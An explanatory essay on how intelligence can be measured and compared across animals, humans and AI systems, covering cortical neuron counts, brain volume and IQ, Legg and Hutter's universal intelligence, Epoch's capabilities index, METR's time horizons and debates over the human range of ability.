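Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whales in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The table combines their figures with earlier counts. The bird figures come from Olkowicz and colleagues (2016). Birds have no layered cortex like ours, so the last column gives their neurons in the pallium, the corresponding part of the brain.

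| | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | – | 6 to 7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
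| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Of all these measures, the number of cortical neurons gives the most plausible ranking. Humans come first, followed by chimpanzees, and a macaw has about as many as a monkey whose brain weighs more than four times as much, because neurons differ in size. In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, but in primates the neurons stay fairly small. By the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues apply, doubling brain mass multiplies the number of cortical neurons by 1.9 in primates but only 1.5 in whales and their hoofed relatives. These formulas are rough, since the one for primates predicts 24.5 billion for humans, 50 per cent more than we have.

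Brain mass and the number of cortical neurons rise almost in proportion among primates, so Deaner's comparison can't show which of them matters. Elephants, whales and birds provide a better test, but they also make it easier to choose a measure that fits the answer. Before counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to ability. By that count, the elephant has 256 billion and a human about 85 billion. She and her colleagues then attributed the elephant's extra neurons to control of the trunk and communication by very low sounds, which is reasonable, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

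Researchers disagree even about how many cortical neurons whales have. In 2007 Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg estimated that the minke whale had 12.8 billion, four times the number in the table. They used stereology, which involves counting cells in small areas of thin brain slices. A similar study estimated that pilot whales have 37 billion, more than twice the human number. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* treats this estimate as the main problem for the theory that cortical neurons determine intelligence. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion.

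Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high estimates on sparse sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But chance alone would produce an error of only about 7 per cent in a count of 215. Choosing unusually dense places would not explain the gap either, because the older estimate implies about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest piece that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted had 4,510.

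Their own count could be too low if the antibody failed to mark some of the whale's neurons. They counted 133 billion other cells in the cortex, which could easily include several billion unmarked neurons. But the low density fits the pattern in other large mammals, and each method has been checked successfully before. The lower count seems more likely, but it comes from half the brain of one whale.

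Switching from EQ to cortical neurons also changes the distances between species. A mouse has about 14 million cortical neurons. A chimpanzee has about 460 times as many as a mouse, while a human has only 2.5 times as many as a chimpanzee. The corresponding EQ ratios were 5 and 3, so the chimpanzee-to-mouse ratio differs between the two measures by a factor of almost a hundred. The difference in neurons is still larger between human and chimpanzee, at nearly 10 billion, than between chimpanzee and mouse, at 6.5 billion. With either measure, which gap is larger depends on whether we compare ratios or differences.

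### Information-processing capacity

A neuron in one species may not do as much as a neuron in another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that the minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's and fewer of the small spines that receive signals. The whale's neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water.

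In 2016, Dicke and Roth proposed that intelligence depends on information-processing capacity, which combines the number of cortical neurons with how densely they are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. Signals arrive sooner when neurons are close together and when their fibres have thick insulation. Humans have the highest capacity by this account, followed by great apes and then monkeys. Elephants and whales have much lower capacities because their cortex is thin, their neurons are sparse and their nerve fibres are slow. Crows and parrots benefit from many small, closely packed neurons.

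This could explain how ravens matched great apes on the cylinder task even though chimpanzees have about five times as many cortical neurons. It could also explain why a pilot whale might not be more intelligent than a human even if it did have 37 billion cortical neurons.

But the capacity is hard to express as a number because researchers don't agree on how to weigh its parts. Suppose one brain has 10 billion cortical neurons and a typical signal delay of 5 milliseconds, while another has 5 billion and a delay of 2. If we divide neurons by delay, the first brain scores 2 and the second 2.5. If we give delay less weight by dividing by its square root, the first scores about 4.5 and the second about 3.5. The order reverses even though the measurements are the same and have a true zero. To find the right weights, researchers would need an independent measure of each species' intelligence,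 which is what they hoped to get from studying brains.

### Matching birds with monkeys

AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to test whether neuron counts predict intelligence across very different brains. It compared two primates and two parrots. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw each have just over 3 billion neurons in the whole brain, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot each have about half as many.

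The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. They summarised the reports under headings such as tool use and care of young and, where they could, left out details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. In the final version, 104 people recruited online rated the complexity of the behaviour on a ten-point scale and said how much each kind of behaviour revealed about intelligence. The analysis covered the 77 who had understood the instructions well enough.

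When the ratings were weighted by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither primates nor birds had a consistent advantage. This weakly supports the idea that a bird's neuron contributes about as much to intelligence as a monkey's.

The advantage of having more neurons came almost entirely from tool use, where the squirrel monkey and the macaw scored more than 3.5 points above the owl monkey and the grey parrot. The two monkeys showed no statistically significant difference in any other category, and neither did the two parrots. The tool-use scores may reflect how much people have studied each animal. The researchers found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, but grey parrots have used tools in captivity. Much of the information about wild grey parrots came from two sources by a single author.

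The raters weren't experts, and nobody has checked this method on species whose ranking is better known, such as humans and chimpanzees. The matching also depends on which neurons are counted. Parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, while mammals have about 0.26 in the cortex, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. A parrot and a monkey with equal totals can therefore have quite different numbers in the part of the brain that Herculano-Houzel considers most important.

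### Brain volume and IQ in humans

People with larger brains tend to have slightly higher IQs. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 across 88 studies of more than 8,000 people. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Gideon Nave and colleagues used scans of 13,608 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a short reasoning test. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in test scores.

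This relationship gives implausible results when used to compare species. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 120 cubic centimetres, a correlation of 0.24 means that an extra 100 cubic centimetres goes with three more IQ points on average. At that slope, chimpanzees, whose brains are about 1,000 cubic centimetres smaller than ours, would have an average IQ of 70, and elephants would have an average IQ of nearly 200.

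The reverse calculation also fails. If we draw a straight line between chimpanzees and humans, each additional 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume corresponds to a tenth of the gap in intelligence between the two species. Slate Star Codex mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The line between species predicts that the men with the smallest and largest brains would differ by almost half the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas the slope within humans predicts a difference of about 14 IQ points, less than one standard deviation.

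The two slopes differ because brain volume varies for different reasons within a species and between species. Besides brain size, humans and chimpanzees differ in the number of cortical neurons, the connections between them, the length of childhood and the capacity for language. If we draw a line between the two species, we attribute the effects of all these differences to brain size. People's brains share the same basic design, and one person's brain may be larger than another's mainly because that person is taller. Men have larger brains than women on average, but Deaner points out that their IQs do not consistently differ.

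People can also differ in intelligence for reasons that hardly affect brain size. Alexander suggests that many harmful mutations make a brain work less well without making it smaller. If so, the range of human intelligence could be much wider than the range of brain volumes suggests, and we couldn't tell how much wider from the volumes alone.

Neuron counts might better connect comparisons between people with comparisons between species if larger human brains are better because they have more neurons. Researchers have often assumed this, but the evidence from finer brain structure is mixed. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* used brain scans and found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test had less dense and less branched dendrites, the fibres through which neurons receive signals. *What single neurons can tell us* describes a study in which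 Natalia Goriounova and colleagues examined neurons directly and linked higher IQs to larger, more complex dendrites. Both findings could be correct, since the studies used different methods, but neither study measured how many neurons people had. Researchers would have to count the neurons of many people with known test scores to find out whether an extra billion cortical neurons makes as much difference between two people as between two species.

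## Measures built to include machines

A computer has no neurons to count, and its response time depends partly on how much hardware it runs on. A measure that covers machines as well as people and animals therefore has to rely on what they can do. IQ tests are a poor choice because a simple program can exploit them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a program that took advantage of the few formats most IQ questions come in, such as finding the missing number in a series or the letters that complete two words. It had no other abilities, so its correct answers didn't mean what a person's would. One way to avoid this problem is to define intelligence without referring to people.

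### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes strategy.

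The definition adds up the agent's rewards over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment |
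| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add 2, but a polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Only 10 is correct on an IQ test. Giving simple environments more weight similarly rewards agents that expect simple rules.

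Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment may behave in a very complicated way and still be easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

By this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it could do nothing in any environment except chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since most environments have some regularity it can use. AIXI, an ideal agent that takes every possible environment into account, would get the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

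Other researchers have questioned the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. An agent could therefore perform very badly in nearly every environment and still have a high score.

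### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for some game, a program in that language can describe the game in very few bits. The choice of reference machine therefore affects how much each environment counts.

Suppose there are only three environments. An agent earns rewards in the first by repeating an action, in the second by alternating between two actions, and in the third by giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Two programs, A and B, try all three.

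| | A's reward | B's reward | Length and weight, machine 1 | Length and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Alternate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| Total score | | | A 0.60, B 0.39 | A 0.34, B 0.61 |

On machine 1, A's score is 0.9/2 + 0.5/4 + 0.2/8, or 0.60, and A is more intelligent than B. On machine 2, B is more intelligent than A, although both programs behave exactly as before.

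A smaller change of machine can alter the scores without changing which agent ranks higher. If a third machine needs two bits for the first environment, one for the second and three for the third, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.44. A is then 1.14 times as intelligent as B, compared with 1.55 times on machine 1.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They noted that one universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the translator's length. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a change of even two bits, as in the table, multiplies or divides an environment's weight by four.

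Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that any program, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that AIXI, if designed for a different machine, scores almost zero on some reference machine. Their argument uses an environment in which one first action leads to full reward for ever and another to none. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that starts with the wrong action then scores less than 0.001, however well it would do elsewhere.

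Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would limit the distortion, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Their proof doesn't show that the choice between sensible reference machines would change whether a person scores higher than a thermostat. It would more probably change how much higher the person scores, which is what a ratio scale is supposed to measure.

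### A test for people and programs

Legg and Hutter offered a definition rather than a test, because no program can compute the complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test for any person, animal or machine. It starts with very simple environments, then moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and simpler ones when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time and have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

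This choice of zero affects what the ratios mean. Leike and Hutter mention a way to set up the original scale, with rewards from 0 to 1, so that a random agent scores 0.5. Every score is below 1, so no agent could be even twice as intelligent as the random agent. With rewards from −1 to 1, the random agent scores zero and any agent that does better is infinitely more intelligent. Doubling a score on the first scale and subtracting 1 gives the score on the second, so the two scales differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

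Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others built a simplified version in the ANYNT project. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) wrote in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that existing tests either had no mathematical foundation or could not cover every kind of subject, and that most had both faults.

*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) describes the simplified test, in which an agent moves between connected cells while two characters, called Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern. The agent receives a reward when it lands in Good's cell and a penalty when it lands in Evil's, so the best approach is to work out where Good will go next.

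He used the test to compare people with Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The comparison used seven environments of three to nine cells, with 350 moves in total, which would take a person about 20 minutes. People saw abstract symbols, so knowing a particular language gave no advantage. They did not see their running total, because a low one might discourage some people and motivate others.

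*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported that Q-learning, a program that relies on a table of past rewards, scored about as well as the human participants. Few people would conclude that such a program is as intelligent as a human. The comparison also favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of its two settings, in 1,000 sessions each, and kept the best. The program received an exact list of who was in which cell, while the participants had to make sense of an unfamiliar screen.

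His other experiments suggest where the program would fall behind. Q-learning earned less as environments became more complex. He estimated complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink an environment's description. Q-learning also earned less when other agents were present, even though they took none of its rewards, because its table then had to cover many more situations. A person would probably soon learn to ignore the other agents.

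Legg and Hutter had anticipated that people might do poorly by their definition. They pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. If not, we could conclude either that people have little general intelligence or that universal intelligence isn't what we mean by "intelligence". Most of us would choose the second, because we are more confident that people are intelligent than that this definition is right.

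A universal test must also give each subject a fair way to respond. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited means of communication would have put him at a severe disadvantage on conventional intelligence tests. Animals that can't grip the objects in an experiment face the same difficulty.

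### Giving machines the tests used on animals

Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which programs attempt tasks from research on animals. A program controls a simulated body that moves around and collects coloured balls, which represent food. Some tasks require going round a barrier, and others require remembering food that has rolled out of sight. In a 2019 competition, developers trained their programs in the arena without knowing what the test tasks would be.

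Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave some of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 programs. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation. The children did much better than the programs when they had to take a detour, keep track of hidden food, or work out where food was by ruling out the other places. Neither group did well on tasks that required a tool.

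The equal scores on navigation make it less likely that the programs failed the other tasks only because they couldn't see or steer. Each test on its own still has the weaknesses of the animal version, and the children may have played similar video games. The programs also date from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how current AI systems would compare with children.

### Scales that use people as the standard

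Another approach measures how much of human ability a machine has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities by how people's test scores correlate. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, also works on the Woodcock-Johnson tests. The list has ten areas worth 10 per cent each, and 100 per cent means AGI.

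| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that hardly any educated adult would have. The ten areas come from correlations among people's test scores, so they may not be the natural way to divide a machine's abilities. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo instead proposes 14 abilities, chosen because an AI system might have some without the others.

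The totals also depend on weighting the areas equally. GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's. If we leave out vision, hearing and speed, which matter little for a system that only reads and writes, GPT-5 scores 63 per cent and GPT-4 scores 34 per cent, a ratio of 1.8. No area can contribute more than 10 points, so a machine far better than any human mathematician gets no extra credit. This cap suits the scale's purpose of showing what a machine still lacks, but it prevents the scale from measuring how far a machine exceeds people.

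In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also published 18 scales that rate the demands of tasks, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model assigns each test question a level on every scale by following written descriptions. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Like item response models, the scales make it possible to compare systems that took different tests, but nothing shows that the levels are equally spaced.

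Scales like these work best if machines and people find the same things difficult. In a 2024 study of several families of language models, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that the models failed more often on questions that people consider hard, but also made mistakes on very easy ones. A test that orders questions by human difficulty may therefore misjudge a machine, much as a human difficulty scale may not suit squirrel monkeys.

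### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids the comparison with people by placing AI models on a scale of their own. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI. Lewis gives the formula in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

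Here σ is the logistic curve from the Rasch model, and each whole benchmark counts as one item. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The Epoch AI index has an arbitrary zero and unit, so dividing one score by another is a mistake, as it is with IQs. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

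The intervals are also uncertain because they depend on the choice of curve. Epoch found that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve did, with both accounting for about 87 per cent of the variation. Lewis doubts that this choice changes the overall picture much, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But he notes that human test developers may have hundreds of questions answered by thousands of people, while Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

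Lewis worries more about changes in the benchmarks. Developers design new ones to separate the best current models, and benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the newer models. The index began to rise faster in 2024, which could reflect faster progress or a change in what the index measures. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the steeper slopes would also fit real progress that Epoch's method had measured correctly.

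### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds out which of the tasks an AI model can complete. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Lewis gives the formula as:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

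Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and α is the slope. This is another item response model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Unlike Epoch, METR measures the difficulty directly instead of estimating it from the models' results.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and α is 1 with logarithms to base 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 73 per cent for a half-hour task and 27 per cent for a two-hour task. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, which would be 23 minutes in this example.

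The time horizon is a form of mental chronometry, but METR times people to learn how difficult a task is for a machine, whereas Jensen timed people's reactions to learn about the people themselves. The formula doesn't include how long the machine takes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Lewis's figures put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

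The horizon also depends on whom METR times. METR found that its own engineers did some maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as the other people it had timed. If its engineers were ten times as fast on every task and METR had used their times, every horizon would be a tenth as long. The ratios between models would stay the same, so the choice of whom to time affects the claim that a model can do a 12-hour task more than the claim that horizons are growing exponentially.

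The single slope can also make a model's 50 per cent horizon fall when the model gets more answers right, which shouldn't happen with a measure of ability. Lewis reports that if we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its 50 per cent horizon falls by about a quarter. Those failures had made the fitted curve flatter. Without them the curve is steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. The model's 80 per cent horizon rises, as we would expect.

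Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article for Transformer, that the benchmark's design is not good enough for its role as an indicator of AI progress.

### A straight line and an exponential

Epoch's index has risen roughly linearly, apart from the faster rise since 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two measures show nearly the same thing in different units, because the logarithm of the time horizon correlates well with Epoch's index. This logarithm also tracks the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with the horizon roughly doubling for each extra 6 percentage points.

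The choice of units greatly affects how large an advance looks. Opus 4.5's time horizon is 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. At 6 percentage points per doubling, the upgrade corresponds to completing about 8 more tasks in every hundred.

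Lewis concedes that this example is partly unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and horizons this long have wide margins of error. On the 80 per cent horizon, the upgrade added only about 40 per cent as much as all earlier progress. But the same thing happens with any exponential. If horizons double every six months, the last seven months always add more minutes to the horizon than all the time before them. Changing the starting point or unit would not affect this.

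He attributes the exponential growth to human solution times, which rise exponentially with the difficulty of a problem, as happens when the times are lognormal. A model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will then manage tasks that take people exponentially longer. The growth in horizons would be real, but it would not mean that the models' ability was growing exponentially.

### Reading the time horizon as real growth

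There is a reasonable case for taking the exponential at face value. METR timed the tasks independently of the models, so the method did not guarantee that success would depend so regularly on the logarithm of the time. Other researchers have found similar patterns in many other fields, though with less careful measurements. Working time also matters because employers pay for labour by the hour. A system that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, even if we wouldn't call it twice as intelligent.

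Our sense that ability grows more slowly may also be mistaken. We perceive brightness and loudness roughly on a logarithmic scale, so a lamp that gives off ten times as much light doesn't look ten times as bright. We might judge ability the same way. Lewis accepts that this is consistent with the numbers, but says we would then have to describe people in the same terms. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would have become many thousands of times better at mathematics. An AI could then be a hundred times better than an expert and still be far from doing what the greatest scientists have done.

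The evidence on usefulness is mixed. While horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software developers found effects on productivity ranging from a loss to a gain of about 20 per cent, with many caveats. Developers have since told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, which suggests a large change in their work. The steady growth of the horizons shows neither the small early effects nor the later change, so the horizon is a poor guide to when a gain in capability will increase output.

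Epoch and METR make more limited claims than many people who share their graphs. Lewis reports that METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy tasks doesn't translate simply to other work, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job for a day. But METR does publish doubling times, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the figure since 2024 at 89 days.

By Lewis's account, Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index, but treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. It also takes changes in the trend as signs that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch has noticed cases that don't fit this view. In one, an earlier version of its index showed the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the first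 advance more impressive. Epoch suggested that it had too little data on early models, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second advance less noticeable. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, since the assumptions behind the index largely determine the intervals between scores.

Both series are better evidence of how models rank than of how far apart they are. We can be confident that Opus 4.6 is more capable than GPT-4 at the kinds of task in these tests, and the time horizon gives a meaningful ratio of task lengths. For wider questions, Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue and employment the least bad, because people already know why they matter. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing samples of models' work side by side.

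## What the spread of intelligence suggests about AI progress

If AI improves at a steady pace, the time between the first system as capable as a dull person and the first as capable as Einstein depends on how far apart those two people are in intelligence. If they are far apart, societies may have decades to get used to machines of roughly human ability. If they are close together, AI could go from barely employable to better than any human within weeks. Much of the disagreement about this distance comes from measuring it in different ways.

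### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot on the left to Einstein on the right. His own puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and continues far to the right for minds that nobody has built. He argues that the idiot and Einstein have very similar brain designs, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most a few minor genetic advantages. He thinks a chimpanzee is much further from either of them.

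Elsewhere Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from evolution. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so the organ can last only if nearly everyone has nearly all of its genes. Einstein is therefore very unlikely to have had a complex brain part that other people lacked, because his parents' genes would have had to combine by chance to produce it. People can still differ in many small adjustments to the parts they share.

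The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared AI progress to a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station", as Matthew Barnett recalls in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. A reader of Overcoming Bias, where the essay first appeared, objected that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the distance from a mouse to Einstein is tiny too. A list of shared brain parts can't show that the gap between a mouse and Einstein is much larger than the gap between two people.

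Brain size allows a finer comparison, which favours Yudkowsky's view. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent. A human has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, equivalent to about 12 successive increases of 10 per cent, and over a thousand times as many as a mouse, equivalent to about 74. Among a thousand people ranked by brain size, the 2nd and 999th are only about six such increases apart. But brain size correlates weakly with IQ, so those two people are very unlikely to be the village idiot and Einstein.

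### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, notes that people's abilities vary widely. In painting, for example, people's work ranges from hard to tell from a photograph to arguably hard to tell from a monkey's. It concludes that the range from mediocre to genius may be many times larger than the whole range below mediocre, though training may explain part of the difference.

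Supporters of a wide human range also point out that an average person could not have discovered general relativity, and in that respect is closer to a chimpanzee than to Einstein. This argument is circular, because people choose such examples from the problems that only the most able humans can solve. Even if everyone's abilities lay within 1 per cent of one another, some problem would be just easy enough for the best person and too hard for everyone else.

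Chess seems to avoid this problem because its ratings cover players at every level. Suppose a hopeless player has a rating of 0, a typical player 1,000 and the world champion 2,850. The table shows the gap between each player and the next, in rating points and in odds of winning.

| | Rating points | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless to typical | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
| Typical to champion | 1,850 | 42,170 to 1 |
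| Upper gap divided by lower gap | 1.85 | 133 |

Rating points suit a drawing like Yudkowsky's better than odds do, because the gaps in the drawing lie side by side and their lengths must add up. In rating points, the typical player is about a third of the way from the hopeless player to the champion. In odds, the upper gap is 133 times as large as the lower one, which someone could cite to argue that champions tower over everyone else. But going up from the typical player by twice the lower gap leads to a rating of 3,000, which is above the champion's. The upper gap is therefore less than twice as long as the lower one, and can't sensibly be drawn 133 times as long. None of this shows how far a mouse is from any of these players, because a mouse has no chess rating.

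### Performance, design and engineering effort

The debate involves three kinds of distance. Distance in performance is how much better one mind does than another on some set of tasks. Distance in brain design is how much one brain's structure would have to change to match another's. Distance in engineering effort is how much work, computing power or time developers need to get from a machine at one level to a machine at another. Forecasting AI progress requires knowing the distance in engineering effort, while Yudkowsky's argument starts from brain design and AI Impacts' starts from performance.

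In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the inference from similar design to similar effort. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. Some can barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. The owner is building a car from scratch and expects that, once it matches the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest. But a mechanic could repair a broken car in an afternoon because its designers have already done nearly all the work, while the home-made car may need two centuries of invention to go equally fast.

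Grace also compares a dead person's brain with a living person's. The two can be almost identical in design, but AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, when it was not about to pass the level of a living one. So similar designs don't imply that developers can easily get from one level of performance to another. It would be different if a machine at the village idiot's level were a damaged version of a much better machine, because its developers would then only need to find the fault.

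Similar designs can also differ greatly in performance. Runners have nearly the same kind of body, but the best are several times as fast as the worst.

Performance is also a poor guide to effort. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and it was far easier to build than a machine that can fold laundry. In chess, we can measure part of the effort in computing power. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that each doubling of hardware made chess programs 30 to 60 rating points stronger. At that rate, going from a beginner's 800 to a champion's 2,800 by hardware alone would take 33 to 67 doublings. Even 33 doublings mean a computer more than eight billion times as powerful, although the beginner's brain and the champion's are about the same size.

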